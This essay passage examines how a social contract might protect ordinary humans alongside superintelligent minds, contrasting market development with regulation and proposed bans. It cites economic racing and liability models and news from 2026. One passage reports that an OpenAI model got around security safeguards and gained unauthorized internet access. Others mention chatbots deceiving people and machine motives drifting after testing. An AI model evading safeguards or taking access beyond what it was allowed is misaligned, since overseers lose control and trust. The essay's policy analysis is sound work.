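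Hume's own examples give little reason to rely on gentle treatment. He thought humans stood in this relation to animals. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position toward American Indians, and to throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The Indians lost both protections even though the inequality was smaller than the Europeans imagined. Hume thought women did better. Men together were strong enough to keep them in subjection, but women could usually break up the men's alliance and gain a share of the rights. Ordinary people might likewise do better among several rival superintelligences than under one, though the rivals might also fight over them.

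Hume thought justice would also be useless if goods were so abundant that nobody needed property, or if everyone were so kind that nobody needed promises. Hibbard hopes for both, with machines that produce wealth for everyone and love people better than other people can. People in that world might live very well without enforceable rights, but they would have nothing to fall back on if the abundance or the kindness ended.

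David Gauthier gave the bargain a modern form in *Morals by Agreement*. He argued that moral principles are principles of rational choice, and that people who stick to agreed terms of cooperation can expect to do better than people who always pursue their own greatest gain. Eggers, in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism*, classes both Hobbes and Gauthier as contractarians, who hold that a rule is acceptable if rational, self-interested people would agree to it because they expect to gain more with it than without it.

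Suppose that the owner of a superintelligent machine can produce 1,000 units of goods alone and a farmer can produce 1. If they can produce 1,003 together, both can gain from the 2 extra units, so weakness alone does not exclude the farmer. But if explaining things to the farmer reduces the owner's output by 5 units, the total falls to 998, and no division leaves both better off. The farmer could still bargain by threatening to cause trouble, unless the owner were safe from it. People now have something to offer as workers and soldiers, but machines might replace them in both roles. If that happened, people would have no claim under a contract for mutual advantage, and by that contract's standard, excluding them would not be wrong.

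### Restoring the claim

Rawls's veil of ignorance changes the result because it hides even people's own intelligence from them, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers explains in *Contractualism and Animals*. Someone who might have an ordinary brain would not agree to a society that did not protect people with ordinary brains. McMahan (1996) quotes Rawls's view that "undeserved inequalities call for redress", which requires society to give more attention to people born with fewer natural assets. Rawls did not regard the natural distribution of talents as a matter of justice in itself, but a brain enhancement that people buy is more like income than a natural talent, so a society could apply his principles directly to who gets it.

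Behind the veil, the parties still know that they are rational agents. According to Carruthers's lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)*, this appears to mean that only rational agents get moral standing. Ordinary humans qualify as long as they can reach the required level of rationality. If superintelligent minds defined that level, they might set it too high for humans. Humans would then not be parties to the contract, so a veil that hides each party's intelligence would not protect them.

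Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, objects to basing justice on a bargain. She argues that even Rawls kept Hume's condition of rough equality, and that this is why his theory has trouble with people who have severe mental disabilities. The Hedgehog Review's *Human Dignity and Justice* (2007) summarizes a related objection. Contract theories assume that the people who make the contract are the same people justice protects, but justice can also protect people who had no part in making the rules.

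Nussbaum starts instead from the dignity of a being with needs. Her "capabilities approach" lists ten things that a just society must make possible for each citizen, including bodily health, practical reason, attachments to other people, and political participation. Citizens are entitled to these even if no one benefits from providing them. The first item, a human life "of normal length", would need rewriting if some people lived for centuries. She thinks people cooperate out of compassion and a love of justice as well as self-interest. *Frontiers of Justice* (Nussbaum, 2006) applies the same approach to the citizens of other countries and to animals.

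Her evidence that people can act on such motives comes from American schools. In 1892 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the schools of Cambridge to exclude a boy with a mental disability because of his appearance and his unusual but harmless behavior. Eighty years later, a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the city must educate such children even if it lacked money. Congress turned the ruling into national law in 1975. The children had gained no bargaining power, so the change is hard to explain as the result of a contract for mutual advantage.

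But the judges and legislators were human, and many presumably had children. Nussbaum can show that the weak have a claim, but only someone with a sense of justice will act on it without being forced. Unequal intelligence is much less dangerous among minds that care about one another, so the assumption about motives is probably the most important of Hibbard's three.

### Unequal intelligence in the law

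Hibbard expects the law to follow the differences in intelligence. The less intelligent would not understand the language and moral concepts of the most intelligent, and he writes that existing precedents mean this "will certainly lead to different legal rights and responsibilities". Hibbard's slides on the same subject put a question mark after unequal legal rights, which is closer to what the precedents support. He lists five of them:

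- In 2002 the US Supreme Court forbade the execution of people with intellectual disabilities.
- In many places, the law does not hold a person responsible for a crime if a mental defect kept him from understanding that it was wrong.
- In the first half of the twentieth century, the United States and other countries sterilized people with intellectual disabilities by force.
- Many countries have a separate legal system for children.
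- Animals have a very different legal status from humans.

The first two precedents protect people from punishment and take nothing away from them, although a court may confine an insane defendant in a hospital. Forced sterilization did take rights away, but most people now regard it as a crime and a reason never to rank people this way again. Childhood is a closer fit, because parents and courts make decisions for a child whatever the child thinks. But children grow up, and the adults in charge were once children and usually love their own. An ordinary human under the guardianship of superintelligent minds would remain in a child's position for life unless the guardians offered an enhancement. The treatment of animals should worry people most. Owners may buy and sell them, and laws against cruelty give them roughly the gentle treatment that Hume thought weaker creatures could expect.

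These cases also count against the inference because courts ask whether someone understands enough for a particular purpose, such as standing trial or signing a contract. People who understand more than enough get no additional rights. Ordinary adults would still understand that theft is wrong and what a lease commits them to if much more intelligent minds arrived, so existing law gives no reason to lower their legal status.

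But whoever controls the law can change the required level. Some American states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and a superintelligent majority could require voters to understand economics better than any ordinary human could. Hibbard's inference is a sound warning about how powerful minds might use the precedents, but it does not show that unequal intelligence justifies unequal rights or must lead to them. Greater ability can also justify heavier duties, as when the law holds a surgeon to a higher standard than a passer-by who gives first aid.

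### Machines as parties to the contract

In the 2005 draft, Hibbard counts intelligent machines as participants in society because they will be able to converse with people. Chatbots already meet that standard, so it is probably too low. Hobbes required more of a party to a contract. He thought people give up rights voluntarily and for their own good, and keep their word mainly because they fear the consequences of breaking it. A machine designed to want only the well-being of humans would have no good of its own to bargain for. It would be more like a public official who had only ever wanted the public's well-being than like a party to the contract. Hibbard says the contract should also provide for the machines' happiness, but thinks they should need only the fulfillment of serving humans well.

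Hughes questions whether forcing a machine always to put human interests before its own is a good model of how to respect another sentient mind. He suggests that if society treated human minds the same way, it might have to re-educate every racist by force, which raises questions about thought police. He also cites Bostrom's principle that anyone who creates a mind should want it to flourish, so it would be wrong to build one that could never exceed an IQ of 120. But he thinks perhaps a mind should not be free to reach an IQ of 120 million.

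Hughes proposes basing rights and restrictions on what a mind can do, whether it is organic or a machine. Machine minds that can understand and obey the obligations of a democratic society would have the right to own property and vote. Any mind would need a license to use an ability as dangerous as a car or a weapon. Abilities comparable to bombs would stay under the control of accountable democratic governments. These rules would also apply to enhanced humans, since he thinks people with superintelligence should be held to the same standards of friendliness and accountability as machines.

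Hughes's proposal avoids tying rights to intelligence alone, but it doesn't deal well with minds that people can copy. If a company ran a million copies of a machine that passed his test, it could add a million voters with the same opinions to an election. Giving the copies a single shared vote would solve that problem only until they began to disagree. Hughes also suggested that perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level. This conflicts with his stated wish to avoid repeating slavery, because a superintelligence could presumably understand the duties of a citizen, which by his own test entitles it to own property.

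If a mind's dangerous ability is its own intelligence, revoking its license means altering the mind or shutting it down, whereas the police can take away a dangerous driver's car without otherwise harming the driver. The test for rights also measures whether a mind *can* obey the law, so a mind that has no intention of obeying could still pass. Societies accept this risk with humans because they can usually catch and punish an offender afterwards. They might not be able to do that with a superintelligence, and Hughes himself warned that a machine's motives could drift, or that the machine could edit them, after it had passed.

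## The case against leaving development to the market

Without regulation, whoever builds a machine chooses its motives before anyone can test them. Hibbard objects that builders will choose values that serve themselves. Other writers add that builders bear only part of the harm they cause, and that competition can lead even careful builders to take less care.

### Who chooses the values

In the 2003 critique, Hibbard expected individual researchers to make the breakthroughs and thought many of them would want AI to serve everybody. But he doubted their wishes would have much effect. Researchers publish their ideas, sell them or work for hire, so wealthy organizations get the ideas. A government may also seize the research, as he says happened with cryptography in the 1970s. He was answering the Singularity Institute's view that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers,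 who would be the most likely to build a safe machine. He also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them, which left companies free to define them as they liked.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, and that the danger is people doing it by accident. He thought that giving a mind any chosen set of values was extremely difficult, and that anyone who learned how could just as well give it values that represent the whole species. In his view, a builder who aimed at one company's profit had not understood the problem. The machine would not do what the builder thought he had told it to do, so Yudkowsky described people who quarreled over its values as "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

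Yudkowsky listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required:

- AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals.
- An AI's power depends on the computing resources behind it, and everyone has roughly the same theory.
- Progress is gradual, and everyone's AI improves at about the same rate.
- Builders can reliably give an AI whatever morals they choose.
- Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
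- The conflict of interest between builders and society matters more than how competent the builders are.

He rejected all six, but conceded that if AI did turn out this way he might treat it as "ordinary politics".

AI in 2026 fits neither man's account very well. Companies sell it as a tool, and the most capable systems run on computers that only rich organizations can afford, much as Hibbard predicted. But the builders do not fully control what they build, and a system can escape their control without anyone being greedy. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access.

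Builders may also sincerely believe things that the public does not. Lotz mentions an earlier Axios report that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. If the report is right, these employees were pursuing neither profit nor a badly specified goal, but that gave customers and voters no more say in the matter.

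Hibbard returned to the dispute in 2012, in a dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the Singularity Institute. Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what humans value. He was more worried about a machine that knew its rich masters' values accurately and dominated everyone else for their benefit. Muehlhauser answered that being able to learn human values is not the same as being motivated to act on them. (A good swindler understands his victims' values very well.)

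Hibbard then argued that every reasonable person regards human extinction as the worst possible outcome, so a machine with a reasonable combination of people's values would avoid it. Muehlhauser replied that many people believe in fates worse than death, that some would welcome a painless extinction, and that the designer would still have to specify what counts as a human. Hibbard admitted he could not prove the technical problem was solvable, and attributed the disagreement to different intuitions. By the end, Muehlhauser was very worried about machines built for a narrow group, but just as worried about altruistic builders who did not take unintended consequences seriously.

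On this point I think the two sides are closer than they sound, at least as far as the market is concerned.

If Hibbard is right, competition rewards machines that serve their owners, and if Yudkowsky is right, it leaves builders less time to become competent. Neither view supports giving governments sole control, because Hibbard distrusted their motives and Yudkowsky doubted their competence as well as the builders'.

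### Harm that builders do not pay for

A builder can have decent values and still take too much risk, because most of a large disaster would fall on other people. Suppose that an owner has $100 billion, all of it invested in one AI company. Launching a new system would earn the owner $25 billion and bring customers benefits worth $75 billion, unless the system causes a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. Whatever the courts decide, they can't take more than the owner has. If p is the chance of disaster, the owner gains on average from a launch when

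25 × (1 − p) > 100 × p

which is true for any p below 20%. For society as a whole, the condition is

100 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p

and p must be below about 1%. At a risk of 10%, the owner can expect to gain $12.5 billion and society to lose $910 billion. Heavier fines would make no difference, because the owner already stands to lose everything. An owner whose company was failing would be more reckless still. With only $10 billion left to lose, he would launch at any risk below 71%.

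Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters. An insurer who believed there was a 10% risk of a $10 trillion loss would charge about $1 trillion for full cover, and nobody would pay that to earn $25 billion. But few insurers could pay out $10 trillion, and none could compensate anyone for human extinction. Fear of extinction would make a selfish owner more careful, but he would still ignore the risk to the other eight billion people.

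Making the owner pay for all the damage can make him more cautious than the public. If he had $10 trillion and were fully liable, he would launch only at risks below 0.25%, whereas the public would accept risks up to 1%. His limit is lower because he would bear all the harm but receive only a quarter of the benefit. Defenders of the market can fairly say that full liability would keep some useful products from appearing.

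It would also fail to stop an owner from launching a system if they put the risk at 0.1% when it was really 5%. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) likewise argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes on expected harm do not produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. They propose instead that the regulator decide whether a system needs a restricted trial first, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

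### Adopting too early

The companies that use a new technology also ignore part of the harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how this affects how fast an economy adopts it. In their model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Each year that passes without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so society can learn by waiting.

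In the simplest version, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × N / (ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the value of everything lost afterwards. It depends on the damage δ, measured in multiples of the new technology's output, the discount rate ρ, and the growth rates g_O and g_N of the old and new technologies. A private firm makes the same calculation but replaces δ with the smaller harm it would suffer itself, so it switches sooner.

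Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, a 50% chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times output. The discount rate is 4%, and the old and new technologies grow at 2% and 2.6% a year. With these figures, full adoption should take about 40 years. They assume private firms count only the square root of the damage, so damage of four times output counts as two. After 30 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 5%. Under the formula, the new technology should be in 29% of sectors by then, but private firms would have adopted it in 92%.

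If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* calls this paradoxical, but it happens because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. A few years of delay also lose only a small part of the total benefit when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future. This result holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

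Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so one of the most harmful uses might come early. A rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe can change that order, while a single tax rate for all sectors can only delay adoption.

The model assumes that society learns as much by waiting as it would by using the technology. If people learned how to use it safely through early use, some experiments would be worthwhile and the firms' haste would seem more reasonable. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this, and also that faster adoption could be best if governments had other ways to prevent misuse. They warn that nobody knows the parameters' true values. The firms in the model are also not trying to beat one another, so it leaves out the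 pressure that probably matters most to AI companies.

### Racing

Builders may risk a disaster to finish first even if they would suffer its full harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

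A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given the others' choices.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the cost are equal when

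s = μ / (e × n)

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With five teams, μ at 2 and e at 1, s is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams it is zero. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
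| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when teams have more knowledge than when they have none. When every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e. It therefore takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and almost none when a rival is close.

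More teams usually mean more risk, but not always. If μ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The model leaves out much that might make a market safer. In the model, safety always slows a team down, teams can't share safety discoveries, and there are no customers. Real customers may avoid a company whose products leak their data or give them dangerous advice, so safety can also help a company win. But customers can punish only the faults they notice, and they may notice a loss of control too late.

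*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a simplified race led to unsafe choices, as did a rival's unsafe behavior. That fits the liability example, in which the failing owner accepts more risk because he has less to lose. The evidence is preliminary because the races were short and these findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance. Every treatment included a rival, so the experiment could not compare racing with working alone.

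States, like companies, can race to develop AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. It also argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate publicly. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy about capabilities makes teams safer in their model, but they also wrote that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

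### The case for the market

Kurzweil argued for an "open free-market system" in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected AI to become part of people's bodies and brains, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us", and he opposed "secretive government programs" to control it. Hibbard (2005) quotes and criticizes these passages in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*.

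The argument is stronger than Hibbard's reply suggests. A company has to persuade people to buy each new product, and they can refuse it or choose a competitor's. Customers can make these choices every day, one product at a time, while voters choose once every few years among parties that differ on everything from taxes to schools. People have no choice about a secret program until it is finished.

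Hibbard asks who "us" refers to. He expects the wealthy and powerful to get the enhancements first, and everyone else to get them later "if they allow it". He thinks that without regulation, the gap between the two groups could grow wider than the gap between people and their pets. He also points out that an open market would have been a terrible way to manage nuclear weapons, and that Kurzweil and Joy had just argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

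The comparison with weapons is weak because ordinary people have no use for a bomb but many uses for AI. Hibbard's question about "us" is much harder to answer. Customers influence a company in proportion to what they spend, and people who never buy its products have no influence, even if the products harm them.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make a more general case against central control. They describe civilization as an existing superintelligence, made up of people, machines, companies and governments, with no single goal. They argue that because people trade when they expect to benefit, voluntary exchange tends, imperfectly, to make some people better off without making others worse off. They doubt that any values a designer wrote down would serve people better. In their view, anyone who knew how to restrain one all-powerful AI should use that knowledge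 to create many AIs with different owners and aims, which would keep one another in check.

Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than design a perfect government. This approach has an advantage over Hibbard's because checks and balances can work without agreement on what is good, which philosophers have debated for thousands of years. OpenAI's founders started from a similar idea. Peterson and colleagues quote Sam Altman, now its chief executive, as expecting that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor.

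Peterson and colleagues also give some of the best evidence against relying on the market. Their plan needs secure computers, because AIs could otherwise break through any limits placed on them. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but companies rarely use them. A secure method that costs even 3% more than the usual insecure one is very unlikely to spread. Small companies skip it because attackers prefer bigger targets, and once those companies grow, they can afford to manage the damage without fixing the cause.

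The three also agree with Bostrom that a hard takeoff is more likely than a soft one, and in a hard takeoff one system might dominate before any others existed to check it. They admit that trade benefits people only while they have skills or capital to offer, and they expect human skills to lose most of their value. They propose giving everyone a share of the unclaimed resources in space. A market would not do that on its own, so even this decentralized plan needs a collective decision about who owns what.

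### Restraint without a law

A defender of the market could still hope that companies would slow down voluntarily when the danger became clear. In the 2012 dialogue, Hibbard thought slowing AI was impossible because businesses, investors, politicians and armies all had strong reasons to speed it up, but Muehlhauser thought persuading a few leading researchers might delay important discoveries by years or decades.

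Events in 2026 gave each of them some support. On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development. Altman agreed almost at once, and Elon Musk also expressed support, according to UA.News's Chinese report, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. OpenAI's September delay followed a failure of its safeguards. On November 30, Anthropic announced that its next model would not begin pretraining, the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities, until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

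UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the lost time. He also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

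In the racing model, a team with a lead can give up some of it for safety. This may explain why Anthropic could pause, since Lotz describes the company as at the forefront of development. If so, the pause can last only as long as the lead. Public agreement between Amodei and Altman may also have reduced enmity, one of the model's factors, though neither company has promised to wait for the other.

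Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step, which seems fair. If the company trained such a model every three months, the rule would keep the newest one out of this research about 15% of the time, and the company could keep using older models in the meantime.

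It is hard to say how much the restraint hurt the two companies. Both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that their pledges unsettled some of their startup customers. Investors showed no sign of alarm. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its share price rose 16% on the day it announced the delay. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because on the same day a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index.

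Companies may have selfish reasons for slowing down too. UA.News cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, who thinks a slowdown would suit the laboratories because each more capable model costs far more than the last. Lower spending would make it easier for investors to see how the companies will become profitable. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but his company sells the chips, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders. These incentives don't prove that anyone is insincere, but they do mean that the companies' restraint might end if their finances changed.

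Restraint by the leading companies also does not bind companies that haven't agreed to it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Amodei on November 30 by proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI wants the whole industry to adopt common safety rules, because otherwise careful companies will lose to reckless ones. Altman and Brockman did not say what should happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei went further and said that only a law could make the whole industry comply.

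Competition law makes voluntary cooperation even harder. It protects customers by stopping companies from agreeing to limit production, so a court might treat rivals that agree to slow down together as a cartel. This risk could prevent an agreement that would end a race, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Governments could solve this by permitting joint pauses or ordering them.

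Critics suspect that the companies want regulation to shut out smaller competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, and that business loses power over an issue as the public pays more attention to it. Amodei says that the rules should apply only to companies that build the most capable models or come close to doing so. He has not specified a threshold and would leave that to a regulator, so small companies and developers of open models can't yet know whether the rules would cover them.

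## Banning or regulating

A law that binds every company could forbid superintelligence or allow it on conditions. Hibbard argued for conditions in reply to people who wanted the technology stopped. Later advocates of stopping it have written much more detailed proposals.

### Relinquishment and human nature

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came to oppose some of the technologies he expected to be developed. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves, so one accident could spread without limit. The dangers of these technologies come mainly from knowledge, which people can copy freely and companies pursue for profit, whereas a nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium.

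Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. He thought settling space would leave most people behind. He also thought protective "shields" would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against, because tiny machines built to defend the biosphere from runaway replicators might attack it instead. He concluded that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and give up certain kinds of knowledge. He set no date or condition for ending these limits.

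Joy modeled his proposal on the US decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Creating such weapons would have taken an enormous effort, but other states and terrorists could then have copied them easily. Similarly, an AI model is very expensive to train, but the finished file is cheap for a thief to copy. Joy expected inspections to be harder than for nuclear weapons because the same research serves commercial and military purposes. He also predicted strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

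The political scientist Francis Fukuyama objected on different grounds in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). According to Hibbard, Fukuyama warned against changing human nature and considered transhumanism, which aims to improve people through technology, dangerous. Hibbard has a similar worry, because he thinks equal rights depend on people having similar minds and motives. Someone who agrees with him could reasonably prefer preserving human nature to writing a new social contract after losing it. They would also have no reason to lift a ban once the technology became safe, because a safe enhancement would still change human nature.

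### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Recent campaigners ask for something narrower than Joy did. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025, and Bloomberg Law covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Statement would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

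Signatories disagree about whether the Statement calls for a ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls the Statement an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The Statement does not specify who decides when scientists agree or how much public support is enough.

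Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much computation would produce such a system, so the treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². The limit is low enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but the treaty would also stop research into better ways of training general ones.

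Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian government. They think having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. Hibbard also fears control by so few people, and a ban that held would prevent it.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The proposals compare as follows:

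| Proposal | What it forbids | How long it lasts | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some kinds of knowledge | Indefinitely | Nothing named |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Until its conditions hold | Scientific consensus on safety and control, with strong public support |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research toward superintelligence | Possibly decades | Conditions might include years of success in aligning AI with human aims, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse and a globally monitored project |
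| US bill, pause | Training or modifying advanced models | Until a new department is ready | A fully staffed department with safety rules in place |
| US bill, ban | Superintelligence and systems with certain warning signs | Permanently | A new law |

What the ban covers could depend heavily on its definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. According to The Standard, the bill covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A machine that only equaled people would be illegal under the first wording but probably not under the second. The warning signs include the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some chatbots can already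 deceive people, so a strict reading would extend the ban to systems well below superintelligence.

A British bill has a similar problem. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, defines superintelligence by its ability to overcome the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. People who built such a system intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life. The bill also forbids AI research that machines carry out with substantial autonomy. That might cover some of the work that Anthropic says Claude now leads, depending on whether a person approves each stage in advance. Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law.

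Both bills would commit their governments to seek an international ban. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had already asked the British government about an international moratorium in January (Hansard, 2026). Browne (2026), a former British defense secretary, argues that all governments should be able to agree on a ban because none gains from a technology that nobody can control. But governments will accept this argument only if they believe the technology would be uncontrollable. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which assumes that the winner would control it.

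### Hibbard's middle course

In 2008 Hibbard called regulated development a "middle path" and cited Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) for it. Hibbard had already been calling for regulation since 2001, but the book gave him an ally among transhumanists, some of whom saw any regulation as interference with their rights.

Hibbard gave four main reasons for rejecting a ban:

- People want health, long life and freedom from work too much to give them up.
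- A ban becomes harder to enforce as technology advances.
- Regulated superintelligent machines could detect outlaw projects.
- A ban could provoke a libertarian backlash that left everyone free to experiment.

Others shared his view that the technology was unstoppable. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that these developments were inevitable and that society should respond with ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

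### Whether people would accept a ban

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults, a sample size given by SiliconANGLE (2025), just before the Statement. Hardin reports three results:

- 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.
- 73% supported robust regulation.
- 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

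If the last two figures both refer to the whole sample, at least 37% of respondents gave both answers. Many people evidently don't see regulation and a conditional ban as alternatives. The exact condition is uncertain, because a summary quoted in the comments under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) refers to proof, a stricter standard than scientific agreement. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the poll showed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He was counting everyone who did not endorse the status quo as an opponent of the race, including anyone undecided.

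The poll is weak evidence against Hibbard's claim that a ban is politically impossible. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and the respondents gave up nothing by supporting one. Some might change their minds if a superintelligence seemed likely to cure their own disease. The midterm elections are also inconclusive. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, but people voted on many issues besides AI. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive his bill in January. Trump could still veto it, and Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him.

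Hibbard also argued against a wider ban than most people now propose. Supporters of the Statement want AI tools for medicine, energy and education, and the treaty makes exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. Nobody knows whether such tools could cure most diseases, but if they could, voters would lose much less by forgoing superintelligence than Hibbard supposed. His strongest point is probably that superintelligence could lengthen lives, since Jones calculated that longer life justified far more risk than additional wealth did.

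### Whether a ban would hold

Past bans don't show that a wanted technology can never be stopped. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and reported cloning monkeys in 2018, but nobody has produced a verified human clone. Many countries forbid human cloning, and few people want it, since there are other ways to have a child. It is therefore a poor guide to how well a ban would work on a technology that could make its owners rich.

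States had stronger reasons to want biological weapons, and the ban on them has a worse record. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against them and then ran a huge secret program, which the convention had no inspection system to expose. This case, Joy's favorite example, shows that one country can give up a weapon while its main rival cheats.

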